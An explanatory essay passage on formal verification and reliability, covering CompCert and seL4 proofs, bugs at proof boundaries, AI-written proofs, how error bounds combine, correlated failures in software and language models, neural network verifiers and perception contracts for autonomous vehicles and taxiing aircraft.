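Some of the difference may have other causes. CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than the large compilers do, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) also warn that a generator can stop finding bugs because of its own limitations. Csmith had apparently stopped finding bugs in two mainstream compilers when other techniques uncovered many more, and it never generated programs with recursion or floating-point numbers. Finding no bugs with Csmith would therefore be weak evidence of correctness by itself. It is much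 stronger evidence when a proof covers the same code, and the bugs that were found were all in parts the proof did not cover.

### A kernel and a helicopter

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls which other programs may use a computer's memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a machine-checked proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, meets its specification. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into tools and methods that others could reuse.

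The proof gives only limited support to composition, because it does not follow the boundaries between components inside the kernel. The parts of such a small kernel depend closely on one another, and many of the invariants concern the whole kernel. Klein's team instead divided the work by level of detail, proving first that a detailed design refines an abstract specification and then that the C code refines the design.

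Composition matters more once the kernel is finished. Later proofs show that seL4 prevents one program from changing another's memory without permission. An engineer can then put an unverified program in its own compartment and use the kernel's guarantee to prove that it cannot corrupt the others, whatever its code does.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested this approach in its HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer and moved the existing software into separate compartments, without verifying all of it. Professional attackers then got control of one compartment, which ran the camera software under Linux, and had six weeks to break out. They could crash the compartment but could not leave it or disturb the rest of the system.

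The engineers protected a large existing system by verifying a small part of it, which is the saving claimed in premise 3. But one team's failed attack does not prove that the helicopter was secure, and the trial did not test whether it would fly well. The proof that seL4 keeps secrets also does not cover a program that learns something from how long another program takes to run.

Yang and colleagues pointed out that an incorrect compiler could undermine the seL4 proof, since the proof was about C code. Compiling seL4 with CompCert, a verified compiler, would not have been enough to solve this. Two verified components compose only if their contracts use the same terms with the same meaning, and the seL4 and CompCert teams had formalised C separately, in different proof tools. Without a proof that the two versions agree, the theorems do not combine. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and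 Klein instead closed the gap by using a tool to check the compiled kernel against its C code.

### Flaws at the edge of the proof

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues searched systematically for such gaps in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. In Chapar, a data store, the proof assumed that no message would arrive twice, but the network code could deliver duplicates. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered.

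A more recent case is similar. In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux, a cryptographic library with machine-checked proofs for much of its code, computed wrong keys and signatures on some ARM processors. Those processors lacked a certain instruction, and the library replaced it with handwritten code that was wrong and that the proof did not cover.

Most of the bugs that Fonseca's team found were what a contract theorist would call false assumptions, and there were few enough assumptions to list. The team could concentrate on a small amount of code because the proofs had made mistakes unlikely elsewhere. However, people who hear that a program is "verified" may stop looking in the places where its remaining bugs are.

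### Proofs written by AI

If a proof takes ten times as much work as the program, few companies will pay for it. AI could change this by writing the proofs. The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a small program checks every step and rejects any wrong proof.

*Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) is a tool that uses language models to write proofs for Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert. When an attempt only partly succeeds, Cobblestone uses the partial progress. A run costs $1.25 and takes 14.7 minutes on average. When the researchers also supplied the structure of a proof or helpful intermediate results, it proved up to 58% of the theorems in a benchmark. The $1.25 does not cover the work of producing that help, which can be the hardest part of a proof.

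In other tests, models must write the program as well as the proof. In a benchmark that Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published in September 2025, the program must be proved to meet a given formal specification. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of each proof automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and on 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof steps. On an older Dafny test that requires only the proof, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

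Most of these tasks are small, and programs that combine several functions have been much harder to verify. The benchmark DafnyComp, also from September 2025, has 300 programs that each chain two to five functions. Thirteen models that had verified 58% of single functions on another benchmark verified under 4% of these programs at the first attempt. With eight attempts, the best model reached 7%. In a chain, each function's postcondition must establish the next function's precondition. The models often wrote contracts that were true of each function but too weak to do this.

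The models tested are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages understate what AI can do now. But the drop from single functions to chains still shows that skill at proving components correct did not automatically bring skill at composing them.

AI can also help write specifications, but the proof checker offers less protection here because it will accept a valid proof that code meets the wrong specification. In Verina, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, models had to turn an English description into a formal specification. The best model produced a sound and complete specification for about half of the tasks. The researchers could measure this because people had already written a correct specification for each task. An engineer working on a new system has no such specification to compare against.

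This problem is much smaller for the contracts inside a system. Suppose an AI divides a program into twenty components and invents a contract for each. If the checker confirms that every component meets its contract and that the contracts together imply the specification of the whole, nobody needs to review the contracts, because a bad one would make the proof fail. Inventing the assumptions in these contracts was the extra work that Lamport complained about, and he accepted division when a computer does most of the work. People then have to judge only the specification of the whole system and its assumptions about the outside world, such as whether the network can deliver a message twice.

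## How error bounds add up across components

Premise 3 also requires the derived result to be strong enough to act on. Engineers can chain proved contracts without weakening the result, because each contract holds in every run. But most guarantees about perception networks or brakes come with an error rate or a margin of error, and combining the guarantees means combining their errors too.

### What testing alone can show

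Guarantees about components have to be combined because testing the finished system for long enough is impractical. A critical system on an airliner is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this requirement is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

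Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To have 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the test must be so long that a system with exactly that rate would pass it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives a λt of about 3, so t is about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years, but *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) notes that budgets for fault-tolerant systems rarely allow more than ten. A large data centre could now simulate three billion hours of driving by running a million simulated cars for four months, but the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

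These figures assume that the system doesn't fail during the test. If it fails once and engineers repair it, the repair may introduce a new fault, so they need another long test to be confident in the repaired version.

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only even odds of surviving the next 1,000. To expect a billion hours without failure, that person would need to have already observed a billion, or have other very strong evidence. Knowing how the system is built from its components might provide such evidence.

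### Adding up failures

Suppose a system works whenever both of its components meet their contracts, which they do with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The probability that at least one of them fails is at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), because the sum counts the runs in which both fail twice. Both contracts therefore hold with probability at least

1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

The union bound, which Vin and colleagues use in ScenicProver, says that a system's failure probability is at most the sum of its components' failure probabilities. It holds however the failures are related. If a hundred components each meet their contract 99.9% of the time, their failure probabilities add up to at most 10%, so the system works at least 90% of the time. With a thousand such components, the lower bound on how often the system works drops to zero, which guarantees nothing.

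The bound is less pessimistic than it looks. If the hundred components failed independently, the system would work 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, of the time. It would do much better only if the failures coincided. If all hundred always failed in the same runs, for example, it would work 99.9% of the time. So when a system needs all its components, correlated failures do no harm, and an engineer can safely ignore the correlation.

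The probabilities must all refer to the same period of use. The car's perception component reports a distance every 0.1 seconds. If each report is within 1 metre of the truth with probability 0.999, an approach that lasts five seconds contains 50 reports, and the lower bound on the probability that all of them are within 1 metre is only 95%. An hour of driving contains 36,000 reports, so the bound is useless. Most bad reports would not cause a crash, but an engineer could use that fact only with a different contract for the controller, perhaps one that tolerates a single bad report.

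Adding up failure rates across components also makes testing harder. If a hundred components equally share a limit of one failure in a billion hours, each may fail only once in a hundred billion hours. Demonstrating that for one component would take 300 billion hours of testing without a failure.

### Probability and confidence

A guarantee from testing has two percentages that are easy to confuse. Suppose a component passes 2,995 tests in a row. A component that fails in more than 0.1% of uses has less than a 5% chance of doing this, so the tester can certify with 95% confidence that the component works in at least 99.9% of uses. The 99.9% is a lower bound on how often the component works, while the 95% means that a component below that bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

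Combining certificates lowers both percentages. With a hundred certificates, the guaranteed reliability falls to 90%, as before. The union bound on the chance that at least one certificate is wrong is 100 × 5%, or 500%, so it guarantees no confidence in the combined result. Even if the tests of different components are independent, the probability that all hundred certificates are right may be as low as 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

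For 95% confidence in the whole system, the engineer needs 99.95% confidence in each certificate, which takes 7,598 successful tests per component. Showing that the system works at least 90% of the time therefore takes about 760,000 tests in total. Testing the whole system directly would show the same after 29 successful runs.

Most of this waste comes from the certificates. An engineer who has the full test records can bound the sum of the hundred failure probabilities directly. If the tests are independent and the sum is more than 10%, the chance of every component passing 30 tests in a row is less than 5%, so 30 successful tests per component are enough. A contract is supposed to hide only the details of a component that other people don't need, but these certificates leave out the test records the engineer needs for this calculation.

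Splitting up a system therefore doesn't make statistical testing more powerful, but it saves work if engineers can prove some of the contracts instead of testing them, or reuse a component that someone has already tested.

### Backups and independence

Adding failure probabilities can only make them larger, but multiplying them makes them much smaller. In the example given for premise 3, two obstacle detectors each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and each serves as a backup for the other. The probability that both miss the same obstacle is

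P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000, the share missed by both is one in a million only if their failures are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss an obstacle when the first has missed it. If the second misses one in ten of the obstacles that the first misses, the share missed by both is one in 10,000. If whatever stops the first detector also stops the second, as happened with Ariane 5's two identical inertial reference units, the share is one in 1,000 and the backup adds no protection. An engineer who doesn't know how the failures are related can guarantee only that both detectors will miss no more than one obstacle in 1,000.

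Butler and Finelli show how much a system's estimated failure probability can depend on assuming that its components fail independently. In their example, three versions of a program run once a second and vote on the result, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as one in a hundred.

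Testing can't settle which figure is right. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would coincide about once in ten billion hours. The true rate could be a thousand times higher, and a hundred years of testing would still probably not show a coincidence. An engineer who assumes independence to avoid long testing would need just as much testing to confirm the assumption.

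Engineers can give physical reasons to expect independent failures in hardware that wears out, such as separate boxes and power supplies. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and separate teams may make the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even teams with nothing in common will produce programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every program gets a random tenth of the hard inputs wrong and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. Two programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate if failures were independent. In general, if p is the average failure probability, the probability that both fail is p² plus the variance of the failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are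 equally hard.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of the assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The programs were reliable, with six never failing and an average of about 700 failures per program.

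Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. Students from both universities made the same mistakes.

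Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that multiple versions are useless. A later review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity*, finds clear evidence that multiple versions bring some increase in reliability over a single version. That finding is qualitative, so an engineer cannot use it as a factor in a reliability calculation.

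### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Developers often have a second language model check the first, or let several vote, because it is inexpensive. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on three sets of tasks. In one set, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Shared wrong answers are especially bad for checking, because two different wrong answers would at least reveal a problem. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

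*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) disputes how to measure this similarity. Two unrelated models may both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Accounting for question difficulty greatly reduced the measured similarity and in some cases reversed earlier findings. *Great Models Think Alike*, however, had found that difficulty mattered little in its data.

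This dispute matters less for assurance than for understanding the models. If the backup fails on the same hard questions as the main model, it fails when it is needed, whatever the reason. But the reason affects the remedy, because a backup trained differently may help if the models share a blind spot, and probably won't if the questions are hard for every model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is φ, the panel is worth about

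k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2. With the same correlation, no number of extra judges could raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed widely, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

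Voting can also be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best of them alone answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of them never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

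Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. But if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. But the stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions.

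The best models of late 2026 make fewer mistakes than those in these studies, but a low error rate doesn't show how the remaining errors overlap. Since the studies differ even on the direction of the trend, an engineer would have to measure the overlap for the particular models and task. The rarer the failures, the longer that takes, as Butler and Finelli showed for ordinary software.

### Bounds that are true but too loose

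A guarantee can also be weak when nothing is random. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. Subtracting one range from another gives a new range, from the lowest possible result to the highest. If x lies between 0 and 1, the range for x − x runs from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or −1 to 1. This is sound, because it contains the true answer, 0. But it is much too wide, because the method treats the two x's as if they could have different values.

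Interval arithmetic is compositional because the range for the whole depends only on the ranges for the parts. It leaves out detail, as a useful denotation should, but it also leaves out important relationships between the parts' values. The union bound similarly ignores how failures are related, though this usually loosens the bound much less.

Engineers can use intervals to check that a network's answer is stable. They let every pixel of a picture vary by a small amount, then calculate the range of each number in the first layer, the second, and so on. If the lowest score in the final range for "pedestrian" is above the highest score in the range for any other label, they have proved that no such change to the picture alters the answer. If the ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the method may have made them wider than they really are.

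Adding the bounds of separate components can overestimate the range of their sum. For example, the tiny network that calculates the disagreement between camera and radar adds max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, so does each term, and interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two terms can't both be positive.

Sensitivity bounds can also become far too loose when components are combined. A component has sensitivity L if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. When one component feeds another, engineers can multiply the two sensitivities to get a bound for the pair. Suppose the first layer of a network doubles one number and halves another, and the second layer halves the first number and doubles the second. Each layer has sensitivity 2, so the bound for the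 pair is 4, but the pair returns its input unchanged, so its true sensitivity is 1. After ten such pairs, the bound is 2²⁰, more than a million, while the true sensitivity is still 1. If the output feeds back into the input, as in a self-driving car, the multiplication repeats at every time step.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They proved a stronger result for networks with a single hidden layer. They considered points a distance of 2 apart and required the network to give the same answer everywhere within a radius α of each point, where α is less than 1. These regions don't touch, so the requirements are consistent. Yet for every α there is a set of such points, with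 a size roughly proportional to 1/α, for which interval analysis cannot prove any single-hidden-layer network correct.

These theorems apply to intervals. Other methods keep more of the relationships between numbers, for example by bounding each number in the network with linear formulas in the inputs instead of fixed numbers. The difference d = x − y lies between −1 and 1. On that range, max(0, d) is at most (d + 1)/2, and max(0, −d) is at most (1 − d)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels d and gives exactly 1, the true maximum of the sum.

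Linear bounds are usually not exact, because a straight line can't follow the bend at zero in a unit's output. A verifier can split the problem into two cases, one where a unit passes its input on and one where it blocks it, and calculate tighter bounds for each. To avoid checking every combination of passing and blocking units, it splits a case further only if the bounds don't settle whether the property holds.

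### What network verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting, won the latest annual competition for such tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how it worked. The organisers gave each tool a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool had to prove the property or find an input that violates it. The limits for one set of problems could add up to six hours at most, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 problems. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150, so it was better to give up than to guess.

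The problems included VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but a tool that accepts a network as input may still run out of time before verifying it. The largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16. Ladner and colleagues write that neural network verification "remains an open problem", unlike the verification of traditionally designed systems.

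Rounding causes trouble too, because many verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact. In earlier competitions the organisers allowed a small tolerance when checking reported violations, so one tool's proof of a property and another's violation of it could both count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result no longer counted against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the outcome of very close cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

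A typical problem in the competition is to determine whether any change to a single picture's pixels, up to a given size, can alter the network's answer. Proofs for 100 pictures of pedestrians would cover only those pictures and others very close to them. They wouldn't establish how likely the next pedestrian on the road is to look almost exactly like one of the 100, so engineers would still have to use testing to estimate the perception failure probability in the union bound.

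## Guarantees for systems that contain learned components

Premise 1 fails for the car's perception network, but engineers can still prove a good deal about the car by leaving the network out of the proof. They analyse the controller and the car's motion, which they understand, and work out what these need from perception. They can then try to establish separately, by testing, whether the network supplies it.

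### A contract on perception errors

The earlier contract for the braking car required every estimate to be within 1 metre of the true distance, which is stricter than necessary. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop and travels 2 m between estimates, so the controller can safely wait for the next estimate only if the obstacle is more than 27 m away. It waits whenever the estimate is above 28 m. The car therefore stops in time if perception gives an estimate of 28 m or less whenever the true distance is 27 m or less. This condition doesn't limit errors at longer distances, so an error of 50 m is harmless when the obstacle is 200 m away.

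The rule covers only this danger. A network that always reports a distance of zero satisfies it, but the car then never moves. Engineers who want a useful car need a second contract that limits false alarms.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, developed a general method for finding such rules. It has three steps:

1. Prove that the system would be safe with perfect perception, using an invariant. For the braking car, the invariant is that the car either began braking in time or still has more than 25 m left.
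2. Find a set of pairs, each consisting of a true value and an estimate, such that the controller's response to the estimate always keeps the invariant true. This set is the perception contract.
3. Check that the network's estimates stay inside the set.

If all three steps succeed, induction over time shows that the system is safe, provided the model of its surroundings covers everything the real surroundings can do.

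Astorga and colleagues' main example is a car that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings. At first, the invariant required that a number combining the car's distance from the centre of the lane with its angle to the lane never grow. No real network could meet that requirement, because near the centre even a tiny error can put the car's estimated position on the wrong side of the centre line and make the car steer slightly outwards. They therefore let the number grow as long as it stays below a threshold, which still keeps the car in its lane.

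The car can tolerate large errors in the middle of the lane, but only very small ones at the edge when it is pointing outwards. The resulting contract is too complicated to write by hand, so the researchers used an algorithm to search for it. They ran LaneNet on 24,144 simulated images with known positions and divided the positions into 40 regions. For each region, a learning program generated a set that contained all of LaneNet's harmless estimates, and a solver searched the set for a pair of position and estimate that would break the invariant. The learning program then used each such pair to revise the set. In the most successful setting, this produced a contract for all 40 regions. The proofs have a small gap because the solver sometimes returned only false counterexamples, and the researchers then accepted the contract anyway.

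In ten of the regions, some of LaneNet's estimates broke the invariant, for example when the car was near the edge of the lane and facing away from the centre. The contract excludes those estimates, but the network can still produce them.

Nobody can prove the third step, because there is no formal description of which images go with which true positions. Engineers can only test it, and only where another instrument measures the car's true position. For a fixed set of test drives, these tests give no better bound on the risk than counting how often the car leaves its lane. This is because, if the proof is right, every departure involves a breach of the contract, but many breaches don't lead to a departure.

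Checking the contract is useful because the result carries over to other conditions. In one simulated drive, the car was in the rightmost of three lanes, but LaneNet detected only two, so the car did not steer back to the right as it should have. This did not break the invariant at low speed, but it would have at a higher speed. Checking the contract exposed the error, which a test of the invariant at low speed alone would have missed.

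Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply the idea while the car is driving. The true position is then unknown, so they invert the contract by computing, for each estimate, the set of true positions that could have produced it. The controller acts on the riskiest position in that set. They prove that the car is safe if the set always contains the true position. To compute the sets, they trained another neural network on about 5,000 recorded pairs of estimates and true positions.

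They tested this in a driving simulator, with real networks detecting the lane and the car ahead, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With the networks alone, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the corrected runs were only 2.8% slower on average. In the 12 runs that remained unsafe, the true position was at some point outside the computed set, so the theorem's assumption was false and its guarantee did not apply. On separate test data, the assumption was false for almost 9% of estimates.

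*VISION-SLS* (2026) likewise guarantees safety if the bound on the perception error is valid. Its method reached 100% safety on a small-scale racing task where an earlier method had reached 93%.

Engineers can get such a bound from data with conformal prediction. Suppose they have recorded 99 errors and sorted them from smallest to largest. The next error has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th, provided that it arises under the same conditions as the others. Engineers need much more data to cover a whole five-second approach, because guaranteeing 95% for all 50 estimates together with the union bound requires 99.9% for each. They need at least 999 recorded approaches, and with exactly 999, the bound at each moment is the largest error recorded at that moment.

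*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gets tighter results by calculating separate error bounds for different states of the system, because errors can depend on the state, such as when a camera image blurs at high speed. It then computes every state the system could reach if the errors stay within these bounds. On two test systems, one of them a small racing car, the sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than with an earlier method that varied the bounds over time. The guarantee is still statistical, and it covers only drives like the recorded ones.

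### The weakest assumption that keeps the system safe

Astorga and colleagues needed sample outputs from the network to find a contract. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive the requirement from the rest of the system alone.

A toy example shows how this is possible. An aircraft taxis along a strip with three positions: left, centre and right. Every second, the perception component reports a position. The controller moves the aircraft one position right after a report of "left", one position left after "right", and straight ahead after "centre". The aircraft starts in the centre and must not leave the strip.

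The controller reacts to each report whether or not it is true, so two "left" reports at the start put the aircraft off the right-hand side of the strip. The aircraft stays on the strip exactly when the numbers of "left" and "right" reports so far never differ by more than one. We found this requirement on the network without looking at any images or weights.

The algorithm of Păsăreanu and colleagues does this for any system with finitely many states:

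1. It combines the models of the controller and the aircraft into one machine and adds an error state, which the machine enters when the aircraft breaks the safety property.
2. It hides every signal that the requirement is not allowed to mention.
3. It groups the states that the remaining signals cannot tell apart. If any state in a group is the error state, the whole group counts as an error.
4. It allows any sequence of signals that could never occur in the system, since such sequences do no harm.
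5. It deletes the error state and every step that leads to it.

The remaining machine accepts the signal sequences that guarantee safety. Păsăreanu and colleagues call it the weakest assumption because any network that keeps the aircraft safe satisfies it.

If the assumption mentions only the network's reports, a monitor on the aircraft can check it during use and reject a dangerous report before the controller acts on it. But the monitor can be far too strict. Suppose that whenever the aircraft goes straight ahead in the centre, a gust may blow it to either side. After one report of "centre", the aircraft could be anywhere, and acting on a report of "left" or "right" might take it off the strip. From then on the monitor accepts only "centre". If a gust blows the aircraft to the right, the monitor will reject the correct report, "right".

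An assumption that may also mention the true position is much more permissive. In the example, it forbids only reports of "left" when the aircraft is on the right and "right" when it is on the left. But the aircraft has a perception network because the true position is not available to its computer. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that mentioning more signals never makes the assumption stricter. They also point out that if the assumption mentions only the reports, there may be no safe sequence.

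The version with true positions is still useful before deployment because it yields simple requirements, such as "if the aircraft is on the right, the report must be 'right' or 'centre'", that developers can test on single images with known positions. Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways, and found the assumptions small enough to understand. They also used the network's measured error rates to estimate how often a monitor would intervene.

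The system also needs a safe response when the monitor rejects a report. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends switching to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. That controller cannot use the rejected report, so it needs another source of information or an action that is safe without one. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but a car on a motorway may have no equally safe option.

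### Replacing the network with a table of errors

A contract guarantees safety if the network meets it, but doesn't measure the danger if the network sometimes fails to. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) calculates that danger for TaxiNet, the Boeing network behind the experimental taxiing system. TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing.

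First they simplified the aircraft's situation to 15 states, combining five bands of distance from the centre line with three of heading. An aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 m from the line or points more than 35 degrees away from it. They then ran TaxiNet on images with known states and counted how often each state led to each estimate. Dividing these counts by each state's total gives a table of probabilities, which replaces both the camera and the network in the rest of the analysis. The table would be the same size for a network a thousand times larger than TaxiNet, which has 24 layers.

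The table has to match the conditions. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was close to the centre line and pointing along it, TaxiNet was correct 499 times but reported 621 times that the aircraft had turned to one particular side. Watson and colleagues therefore made separate tables for bright and dark conditions.

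Each table is a probabilistic component. It composes with the controller and the aircraft's motion by the same sum over intermediate values that gave the braking car's probability of stopping, and the result is the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one time step. Watson and colleagues then summarise a stretch of 20 steps by the probability of ending in each state and the probability of failing on the way.

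These summaries make it easy to join stretches. In one of their small examples, an aircraft has two possible states. From the first, a stretch ends in the first state again with probability 0.6, in the second with 0.2, and in failure with 0.2. From the second state, the probability of failure is 0.1. An aircraft that starts in the first state therefore fails within two stretches with probability

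0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues calculated the worst case over all starts in which the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of being near the centre line and pointing along it:

| First stretch | Second stretch | Worst-case probability of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bright | bright | 0.030 |
| bright | dark | 0.323 |
| dark | bright | 0.368 |
| dark | dark | 0.551 |
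| pooled | pooled | 0.307 |

The last row uses a single table made from all the images, as earlier work did. This in effect assumes that the light changes at random at every time step. The pooled figure is ten times the true figure for an airport that operates only in bright light, and little more than half the true figure for one that operates only in the dark.

Composition saves time when there are many stretches. Computing all the TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds, and after that, analysing a new sequence took almost no time. Without summaries, a standard probabilistic model checker took 482 seconds for a sequence of 64 bright stretches. But it took only 7 seconds for two, so an engineer with a single short sequence would finish sooner without composition.

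Often nobody knows in advance how many stretches there will be or how the light will change. For this case Watson and colleagues have a rule that resembles the one for loops. They look for a condition on the aircraft's position that is true again after every stretch, bright or dark, if it was true before. If each stretch then fails with probability at most ε, k stretches fail with probability at most

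1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With bright stretches only, they could prove this for an ε of 0.01, so ten stretches fail with probability at most 0.096. With bright and dark stretches in any order, they used an ε of 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.52 for two stretches, 0.84 for five and 0.97 for ten. (The 0.52 is lower than the 0.551 in the table because the rule excludes some of the worse starting positions.) The bound is sound, but after ten stretches it is hardly better than no guarantee, because it covers the worst light on every stretch and the worst position that the condition permits at the start of each one.

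Loose bounds can still help engineers find a weakness. In a second case study, a simulated racing car had an ε of 0.74 per section of track if the track could contain left turns, right turns and straights in any order, and 0.13 if it had no left turns. Neither figure is good enough for a real car, but the designers would know to work on left turns.

Watson and colleagues advise readers to treat the high probabilities of failure with caution because the models are so coarse. The method also assumes that the chance of each error depends only on the light and the current state. But real errors can persist because successive images look alike. For example, a wet patch on the taxiway may stay in view and cause the same misreading repeatedly. Counting errors in separate images cannot reveal this persistence, and an aircraft is much more likely to leave the taxiway when errors occur in a row.

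### Combining proofs, guarantees and simulation

The contracts that Vin and colleagues wrote for emergency braking are part of a larger framework, ScenicProver, which combines proofs with test results. An engineer can prove some contracts, test others in simulation and assume the rest. ScenicProver then calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its contract, and prints the argument with the evidence for each step.

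In the braking example, the car has to stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. It has three distance sensors: a radar, a laser and a camera with a neural network. The radar's makers guarantee an error of at most 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide. The laser's makers guarantee the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee.

The car uses the median of the three readings. If two readings are within 0.1 m of the true distance, so is the median, however wrong the third is. When both guarantees apply, Vin and colleagues can therefore prove that the median is accurate without testing the camera. Both applied in 35% of the scenes in their model of the road. ScenicProver counts these scenes as passed and spends its simulation time on the other 65%.

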